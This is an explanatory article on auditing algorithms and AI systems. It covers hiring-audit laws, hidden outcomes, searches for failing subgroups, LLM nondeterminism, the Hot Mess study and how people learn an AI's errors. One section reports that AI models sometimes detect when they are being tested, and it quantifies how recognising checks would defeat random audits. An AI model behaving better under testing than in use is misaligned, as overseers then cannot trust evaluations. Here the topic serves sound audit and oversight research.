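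A company also has to want to correct its algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues treat spending as a reasonable but unfortunate choice of target, and Mullainathan believed the manufacturer hadn't meant to discriminate. But in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that hospitals and insurers that want to maximise profits may want to predict costs, even though society would prefer them to find the sickest patients. In that case, the algorithm did what its buyers wanted, and changing the target would be technically easy but against their interests. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that the problem is partly regulatory.

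Mullainathan's remark that training does little to change people's unconscious attitudes comes from a newspaper column and includes no figures to compare with the 84%. The comparison also somewhat favors the algorithm, because the researchers changed the algorithm's goal, whereas such training is meant to change how managers behave without changing the employer's hiring procedure.

An employer can change the procedure too. Some orchestras, for example, have introduced blind auditions, in which the judges can't see who is playing. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that handled their contact with applicants more centrally, which they measured by how often callbacks came from the same phone numbers. They suggest that companies might reform by adopting the recruiting policies of competitors that discriminate less. The finding is only a correlation, and centralised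 companies may differ in other ways, but it suggests that an organisation might reduce discrimination without first changing its managers' attitudes.

Outside pressure may also help, though the evidence is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that federal contractors, which face stricter rules on equal opportunity, treated Black applicants no better than other employers did. Kline and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found smaller racial gaps among contractors. Neither study followed employers before and after a change in the rules, so neither shows how much a rule would reduce discrimination.

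Changing the habits of many separate employers has been slow. Kline and colleagues cite a review of recent American correspondence studies in which white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants. But a regulator wouldn't have to reform every employer at once, because discrimination is concentrated. The 23 companies that Kline and colleagues identified accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in their experiment.

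## What can keep an algorithm's errors hidden?

Obermeyer and colleagues could diagnose the hospital algorithm because they had its scores, the patients' medical records and the outcome it was built to predict. Few auditors get all of these. Even an auditor with full access may not know how rejected people would have fared, or may never think to test the algorithm on the group for which it fails. Some systems also behave better in tests than in use.

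### Access to the model and its records

Katyal's 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* described trade secrecy as a central obstacle to holding algorithms to account. Courts had even denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them. Katyal expected little from legislators and proposed more protection for whistleblowers inside companies. Since then, some governments have passed laws that require companies to disclose more.

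New York City was the first to require audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies when an employer relies on a program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer's main duties are to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

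The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose program had a ratio of 0.3 could satisfy this law by publishing the number, though it might be breaking others.

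About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from only 18 and notices from only 13. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Two employers can use the same model and have different duties if one gives the model's scores more weight. An employer with no published audit may have no such software, consider its software exempt, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish.

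The law also gives employers a reason not to look for problems. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Most employers lease their software, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's training data or how the model works.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, and at least one produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other auditors pooled records from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the program treated applicants at any one of them.

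In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all 20 were women. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all of them advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, that figure would fall to 28%.

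The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% never reached the department. According to a summary of the comptroller's findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that hadn't disclosed their use of AI.

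Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner with the power to issue subpoenas. But the city has a similar problem with its own software. A 2026 state audit found that the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

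The European Union's AI Act goes further on record-keeping. As published in 2024, it requires "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to log their operation automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months, and regulators can demand the documentation and training data. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

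American states have mostly taken other approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The notice doesn't enable anyone to test the software. California's rules, in force since October 2025, are more useful to an investigator because they require employers to keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

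Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public archive of audits in a standard format, with a version number for each program. They had seen employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before they had saved a copy. An archive would solve that problem, but auditors would still need access to the vendor's model and to records of real decisions. A regulator that can demand both is probably the best solution. Human decisions are no more open by default. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose discrimination by human reviewers, so an applicant who avoids the software can't compare it with human review.

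### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank eventually learns which borrowers fail to repay, but never which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records show only one of the two kinds of mistake it can make. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, point out that employers and colleges likewise see how well people perform only if they hire or admit them, and that police officers see whether people carry contraband only if they search them.

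Gaps like these can also mislead an algorithm that learns from the records. Suppose two groups of 1,000 pedestrians each include 200 people who look nervous, 80 of whom carry contraband, and 800 who look calm, 20 of whom carry it, so the true rate is 10% in both groups. Police search only the nervous people in group A but discriminate against group B by searching everyone in it. Nobody records who looked nervous. The algorithm's estimates of the two groups' rates depend on how its builders use the records.

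| What the algorithm learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 40% | 10% |
| Contraband, counting everyone else as having none | 8% | 10% |
| Whether the police search someone | 20% | 100% |

In the first row, the algorithm reverses the discrimination, because the police searched only the most suspicious members of group A. In the other two rows, it passes the discrimination on. Rambachan and Roth prove a general version of this result for decision-makers who discriminate and also use information that isn't in the records. The usual test on held-out cases wouldn't expose the error in the first row if those cases came from the same searches, because 40% of those in group A would have contraband, as the algorithm predicted.

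Accepted people's behavior may be a poor guide to how rejected people with similar records would have behaved. The decider may have rejected someone because of something that isn't in the records, such as a defendant's threats in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on human and algorithmic predictions in criminal justice, explains how the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and other researchers dealt with this problem.

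The researchers chose bail because the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be rearrested. A judge sentencing a convicted offender may also care about punishment or deterrence, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender isn't necessarily a mistaken prediction. Bail cases were also randomly assigned to judges, some of whom released many more defendants than others. Since each judge saw a similar mix of people, the defendants a lenient judge released included some whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the researchers could see whether they fled or were rearrested.

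In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 140 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 fail to appear. The researchers have the algorithm pick the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 900. If 55 of those 100 failed to appear, jailing all 100 would have left 800 people released and 85 failures to appear. The algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 25 fewer failures. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900.

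This comparison can't show what would have happened to the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For such defendants, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Other studies in the Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found more mixed results. Rambachan reanalysed the bail data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved outcomes where they made such mistakes, but replacing every decision was better only under some views of how to weigh jail against crime. Another study found that a simple risk score used in American courts produced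 more false alarms than judges did. In a third, some of the 62 judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of facts it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances.

Even recorded outcomes can be wrong. Many studies count a new arrest as reoffending, but police miss many crimes and look harder for them in some places than in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies more when they measure whether people appear in court, because that depends less on policing.

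The comparison in the bail study was possible only because the judges differed in average strictness (level noise). If a city replaced all its judges with one algorithm and a fixed cut-off, every defendant above the cut-off would go to jail, and none of them could prove the prediction wrong. The algorithm would be more consistent than the judges, but its unnecessary detentions would be harder to find.

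An organisation can compare an algorithm's predictions with actual outcomes by making a few decisions at random. Suppose a bank normally rejects anyone with more than a 20% predicted risk of default. It could lend to 300 randomly chosen applicants whose predicted risk is between 20% and 30%. If the model predicts that 25% of them will default and only 45 do, the actual rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The bank would then know that the model had overestimated these applicants' risk.

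The experiment leaves the bank with 45 bad loans. Two people with identical applications can also get different answers, which is the kind of unequal treatment Sunstein hoped algorithms would end. That may be acceptable for small loans, but a court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing people it believes to be dangerous. The court could randomise only close to the cut-off, but it would then learn little about defendants far above it.

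### Groups that nobody thought to test

An auditor with the model and all the outcomes can still miss an error by checking the wrong groups. Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare applicants by race and sex, and lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An audit of race and sex wouldn't have tested for the age discrimination in the first American settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, which concerned a program that automatically rejected older applicants.

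An algorithm's errors can stay hidden when the group they affect has no legal or everyday name. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs. If its training pictures include no black cats, it may mistake black cats for dogs. It may also mistake a cat on grass for a dog if most of the dogs in the training pictures were on grass. These errors follow a pattern, but the pattern is hard to see among thousands of images, and a list of standard categories wouldn't include "cats on grass".

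An auditor also can't simply check every possible group. If an algorithm uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, there are 9,120 ways to define a group by three of them, such as renters under 30 with no car. Images and free text have no such list of facts to combine.

Researchers have therefore built programs that search for groups of failures. A typical program starts with cases that have reference answers. It represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists, and looks for clusters in which the model is often wrong. A person or another model then tries to describe what the cases in each cluster have in common. If the description is "cats on grass", the investigator can check whether the model also fails on new pictures of cats on grass.

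The last step is important because a search through many groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases everywhere, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 100 cases. By chance alone, about 28 groups will contain at least ten errors, twice the average rate. If those 28 groups were tested on new cases, only about one would look as bad again, whereas a real blind spot would show up both times. Determinism doesn't prevent these false leads, because they depend on which cases were in the sample.

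Searches of this kind have had limited success. In 2022 Eyuboglu and colleagues tested a method called Domino on 1,235 known groups of failures, mostly in image models. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Ahn and colleagues add that automated searches turn up many patterns with no clear meaning, and that finding a cluster of errors doesn't explain what caused it. Their system instead helps people compare the model's mistakes, propose a cause, such as the grass, and test it.

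Newer methods may do better, but any search can find only the errors that appear in its test cases. If those cases include no black cats, no clustering method can discover that the classifier fails on them. To address this, other researchers have asked members of the public to look for inputs that a model gets wrong. In everyday use, complaints can also reveal errors, but only if the people affected can tell that something has gone wrong.

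### Systems that recognise a test

An audit can also miss errors if the system behaves differently in a test than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without any AI. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of them contained software that could recognise an emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

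The software could be deterministic and still mislead the testers, because its input in the laboratory, where the steering wheel never moved, differed from its input on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same reassuring result.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. In 2026, AI developers reported signs of this in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Models sometimes appear to detect when they are being tested, perhaps because the situation looks artificial. This doesn't prove that they behave differently as a result, but it makes good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because a model that had learned to behave well only in tests would produce the same results.

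Random checks could become much less effective even if a system recognises only some of them. Suppose a system fails on 1% of real cases. As calculated earlier, 300 checks with reference answers would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the system recognises nine out of ten checks and never fails on those, its failure rate in the test falls to 0.1%, and the chance of seeing a failure falls to about 26%. The auditor would need roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95%, and no number would be enough if the system recognised every check.

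The best way to catch a system that behaves differently when tested is to examine its ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. An auditor can compare a random sample of the system's past decisions with reference answers. The system could not have adjusted those decisions for a test, because there was no test to detect when it made them. This method requires the kind of records that the European rules will demand, and it reveals errors only after they have affected someone.

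An auditor can also base experiments on recorded cases, because a deterministic program can't distinguish a replay from the original if the input is identical. This is harder with an AI agent that browses websites or sends emails, because the auditor has to simulate the outside world's responses, and any flaw in the simulation may let the agent detect the test.

People change their behaviour when they are watched too. A hiring manager who suspects a test can be more careful that day, so researchers keep correspondence studies secret from employers.

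## Do current AI systems repeat their errors?

A risk score like the one in the hospital study is the same whenever someone enters the same record. Language models, which employers, doctors and programmers now ask for judgments, often respond differently to the same question. If their mistakes also vary, an investigator can't prove much with two runs but may notice more easily that something is wrong. How much their mistakes vary depends on where the variation comes from and whether it changes the answer or only the wording.

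### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

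A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. If token *i* has the score *yᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*yᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model is assessing a job application and has only two plausible next tokens, "interview" with a score of 2 and "reject" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "interview" 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the program simply takes the token with the highest score, and the applicant should get an interview every time.

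Even the random draws are repeatable in principle, because they come from a generator that always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting number, or seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the model, the text it receives and the way the computer does its arithmetic also fixes the output. Of these, the arithmetic is the hardest to keep the same.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

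Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. A program that added them in thousands of shuffled orders got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

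Every score in a language model comes from many sums like these. To save time, companies process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software arranges the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer someone gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is, though what the other users wrote makes no difference, according to Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-42*. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, call varying batch sizes the largest source of this inconsistency.

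The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again under simulated traffic. The two replies to a request commonly began with hundreds of identical tokens, but quickly diverged after the first difference because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that batching noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but barely affects those near 0 or 1. A model is therefore most likely to change its answer when it had given more than one option a substantial probability.

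This happens much more often with some models than others. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was small, and it counted a single changed character as a mismatch. Some prompts, such as one asking for a haiku about the ocean, had no correct answer. The test shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text from a commercial service, but it didn't measure how often either model's factual answers changed.

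A model's answers can be much more consistent than its wording. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which five models answered the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero. On logic puzzles, GPT-4o produced identical text in all ten runs for only 37% of the questions, but it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of them. On college mathematics, it never produced identical text across all ten runs, and it chose the same option every time for only half of the questions. GPT-4o is long out of date, but auditors still need to compare a model's decisions rather than its wording, and to do so on the task they care about.

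### The price of identical answers

Engineers can remove the variation that comes from batching by rewriting the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025. According to a forum post about the work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies before the change and only one after it. Atil and colleagues got the same result more simply, by running a small model on their own machines without the usual methods for saving time.

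Making answers repeatable slows the system down. Gond and colleagues measured a system handling 11 requests at once at 931 tokens per second. When just one of the 11 users needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. They propose a faster method, in which the system writes at full speed and then rechecks each stretch of text in batches of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back and continues from the last one that did. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no such correction, and users who don't ask for repeatability aren't slowed down.

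So a company that runs its own model can make it deterministic if it accepts some delay, but customers of a commercial service usually can't. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning to developers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reported in September that commercial services still didn't guarantee identical outputs at temperature zero. Besides batching, it lists another cause: providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. An auditor who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model under the same name.

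Deterministic arithmetic also isn't enough to make an AI agent repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund. On one run it might check the customer's account first, on another ask a question, and on a third pass the case to a person. Some of this variation comes from random draws, but the agent also reads databases and web pages that change from hour to hour. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent those changes, so to repeat a run the company would also have to save everything the agent read and feed it back in.

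### How often is the wrong answer the same wrong answer?

A model whose wording varies may still make the same mistake every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models general-knowledge questions with four options each, repeating every question ten times. It counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The results allow a rough estimate of how many of the wrongly answered questions got a consistent wrong answer.

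| Model | Consistently wrong, temperature 0.3 | Consistently wrong, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 61% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 80% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 94% |

The three larger models mostly repeated their mistakes, even at a temperature that allows a lot of randomness. The small Llama model repeated its mistakes much less, especially at the higher temperature. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and had to name an option without reasoning first, so today's models may behave differently.

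The figures for Qwen 2.5 also show how variation can help a checker who has no reference answers. The model's accuracy was between 82% and 83% at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. At 0.3, it answered 4% of the questions inconsistently, and these included only about an eighth of its mistakes. At 1.0, it answered 13% inconsistently, and these included about two-fifths of its mistakes. Slightly more than half of the inconsistent answers at 1.0 were wrong, compared with roughly one in nine of the consistent ones. Raising the temperature therefore made the errors easier to notice with almost no loss of accuracy, but more than half of them still went undetected because the model made them every time.

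### The Hot Mess study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to measure how much models repeat their errors. They asked whether AI failures look like the competent pursuit of a goal the makers never intended, which some researchers fear from very capable AI, or more like the blunders of a "hot mess" who doesn't consistently pursue anything. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into squared bias and variance (the square of the noise). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run, and approaches 1 if its mistakes are nearly all one-offs.

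The measure is easiest to follow for programming tasks, where automatic tests either pass or fail. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a share *p* of runs. Scoring a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, the average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*. If the code fails the test in 3 runs out of 30, the error-incoherence is 0.9, and if it fails in all 30, it is 0. Over many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a test that failed on one run would pass on the next, so it estimates the share of errors that a rerun would reveal.

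Hägele and colleagues calculate bias for each question separately, so mistakes on different questions can't cancel out. Error-incoherence therefore measures whether errors are repeatable. Like Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score for AI agents, it can't show whether the errors follow a pattern.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025, on difficult science questions, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. On one safety question, which the researchers picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run. To study the effect of size, the researchers used Qwen3, a family of models that share the same design, and added a general-knowledge test. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples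 in the prompt, using ten sets with three runs each. Some of the variance on those questions therefore comes from changes in the prompt, so the measured variance probably overstates how much the models would vary if the prompt stayed the same.

#### Longer reasoning, less repetition

The clearest finding was that errors became less repeatable the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models spent on them, error-incoherence rose with time for every model. This could be because models vary more on hard questions, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the 30 answers to each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true on the software problems when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few.

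Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger allowance may give a model more chance to go back and correct itself. An unusually long answer under a fixed allowance may instead be a sign that the model got lost, though the study didn't test this.

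Model size had mixed effects on how repeatable the errors were. As the Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions the variance fell faster than the bias, so the remaining errors became more repeatable. On the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the researchers call this trend noisy. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave similar results on the general-knowledge test, except that Llama 3 didn't show the rise on the hardest questions. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger versions reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

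#### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, which means running a model several times and combining the answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to group size, and the bias didn't change.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12, so that its error is 0.16 and its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.75. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error to 0.07, but more than half of the remaining error is now bias, which is harder to notice. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

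### Objections to the study

Much of the published criticism concerns what the study implies about dangerous AI. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a blogger called RobertM objects that the study emphasises experiments in which larger models were less coherent, although in most of its experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the relationship between size and coherence is complex, and that greater intelligence at least doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He called the relationship between task length and coherence "extremely robust", and RobertM agreed that the study could have honestly reported that result.

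RobertM also complains that "incoherence" is a misleading name. A model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors varied, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Another member of the team conceded that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* raises a more technical objection to comparing long and short answers to the same question. It suggests that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support almost any of them. The extra variation would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. This doubt about the cause is reasonable, but it matters less to an auditor, who can still expect long answers to vary more.

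*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received much earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. The post proposes testing for the first cause by repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. Nobody had run the test when the post appeared, but comparing failure rates with and without the reminder over many runs is a sensible way to investigate an error that varies.

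No one seems to have published a replication on the models of late 2026. These models can work for much longer than those in the study, and if the finding about length still holds, their failures on long tasks should vary a good deal from run to run. But they also make fewer mistakes, and we can't reliably predict from the study what mix of errors remains.

### Looking for a fault that comes and goes

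Suppose an agent does something harmful, such as deleting a file it should have kept, in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent. By the earlier formula for random checks, a developer needs 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A developer who stops after 100 runs has a 45% chance of missing it. As with intermittent software faults, one successful run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The developer would need another 373 clean runs to be similarly confident that the fault no longer occurs at its old rate.

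Partial repairs are even harder to confirm. If the developer thinks a change has halved the error rate from 0.8% to 0.4%, they would need about 5,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. That many runs is feasible for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but would be very expensive for an agent that works on each task for a day.

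The developer also has to decide whether to repeat one case many times or try many cases once. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the agent fails on 0.8% of runs of every case, or on every run of 0.8% of cases. In the second situation, running a single case 373 times would almost certainly reveal nothing, because that case probably isn't one of the bad ones. Running 373 different cases once each gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure in either situation. Trying different cases is therefore the better way to find a fault, provided the developer can tell whether each result is right. Repeating a case is useful afterwards, to measure how often a known failure happens and learn what makes it more or less likely.

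These calculations depend on the runs being independent, which they may not be. If the agent deletes files only when a certain website is slow to respond, 373 runs on a quiet night might all succeed, while several runs on a busy afternoon might fail. Spreading the runs over different days and conditions makes it less likely that all of them miss the problem.

A model whose answers vary is still much easier to study than a person whose answers vary. A developer can run the model hundreds of times, and can save the seed, the model version and everything the agent read to try to reproduce a failure exactly.

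### When chance becomes a fixed decision

A deterministic program's decisions can also depend on chance events during its training. Training a model usually involves random choices, such as the numbers the model starts with and the order in which it processes the examples. Fu and colleagues cite research in which training the same image-recognition network several times with identical settings produced versions with substantially different outputs.

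Suppose a bank trains two models on the same records with the same method and changes only the random seed. Each model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 loan applicants. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, as in the earlier example of two checkers, the models share 71 mistakes and disagree about 58 people. The bank has no reason to prefer either model based on accuracy, but whether those 58 people get a loan depends on the seed.

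Once the bank puts one of the models into use, the effect of its random seed is fixed. An applicant rejected because of the seed will be rejected every time they submit the same details, whereas a human loan officer at another branch might have approved them. A noise audit of the bank would find no disagreement, even though the decision was as arbitrary as a coin toss between two officers who disagreed.

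The bank could easily find these cases by training 20 versions with different seeds and listing the applicants whose result changes. It could then send those applications to a person or use the average of all 20 scores. This would not reveal the mistakes that every version makes, but it would stop the bank from treating a near tie as a firm answer. Someone who has only the finished model can't find these cases, however many times they run it, because the random choices were made during training. The auditors of New York's hiring software were typically in that position, since they couldn't examine the vendors' training data.

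## Do people notice AI errors when they review one case at a time?

An auditor with enough access can run a model hundreds of times or compare thousands of its decisions, but people who use AI at work rarely do either. A doctor sees one recommendation for one patient and decides whether to follow it, and many laws and policies rely on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. The doctor can't tell from one output whether an error is consistent. But someone who works with the same system for months might learn which cases it gets wrong, and that should be easier if its errors follow a pattern.

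### Learning when to overrule an AI

The most direct test is in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), where online workers played a game inspecting objects on an assembly line. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the answer independently. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule that made an object defective was random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn when to distrust Marvin, from feedback after every round.

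If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its advice earns an average of

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16

cents. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8, so workers should accept only when they are more than 80% sure that Marvin is right.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object with two particular features, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One worker began to overrule Marvin on small red circles after losing money on one, then lost more on small blue circles before she realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds. Workers did worse when the pattern took longer to describe (for example, "red squares and small circles") and when the objects had more visible features.

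Bansal and colleagues also made the pattern less reliable. In two versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description, but never wrong about the others. Workers found this harder, especially at 70%, but improved with practice and eventually made the best choice. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't. Workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's advice on objects that didn't fit earned an average of only 1 cent, and one mistake cancelled the earnings from four correct acceptances.

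The experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each version had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. The workers also found out after every decision whether they had been right, which a doctor or loan officer may not learn for years, if ever.

These results are evidence that patterned errors are easier to learn, but not that deterministic errors are. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases the model distinguishes may look the same to a person. If a deterministic program misjudges only patients with a certain blood test result, its errors will seem random to a nurse who can't see that result. What people learn can also go out of date. The researchers cite their earlier work, in which an update that made an AI more accurate sometimes led to worse decisions because it introduced errors in cases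 where people had learned to trust the AI.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a language model. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted in July that little research had compared different patterns of AI error. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) takes a related approach and tells users the pattern instead of waiting for them to discover it. A language model looks at questions that an AI answered correctly and incorrectly, then describes the types the AI tends to get wrong. The model is told to avoid vague words such as "complex", which would do little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

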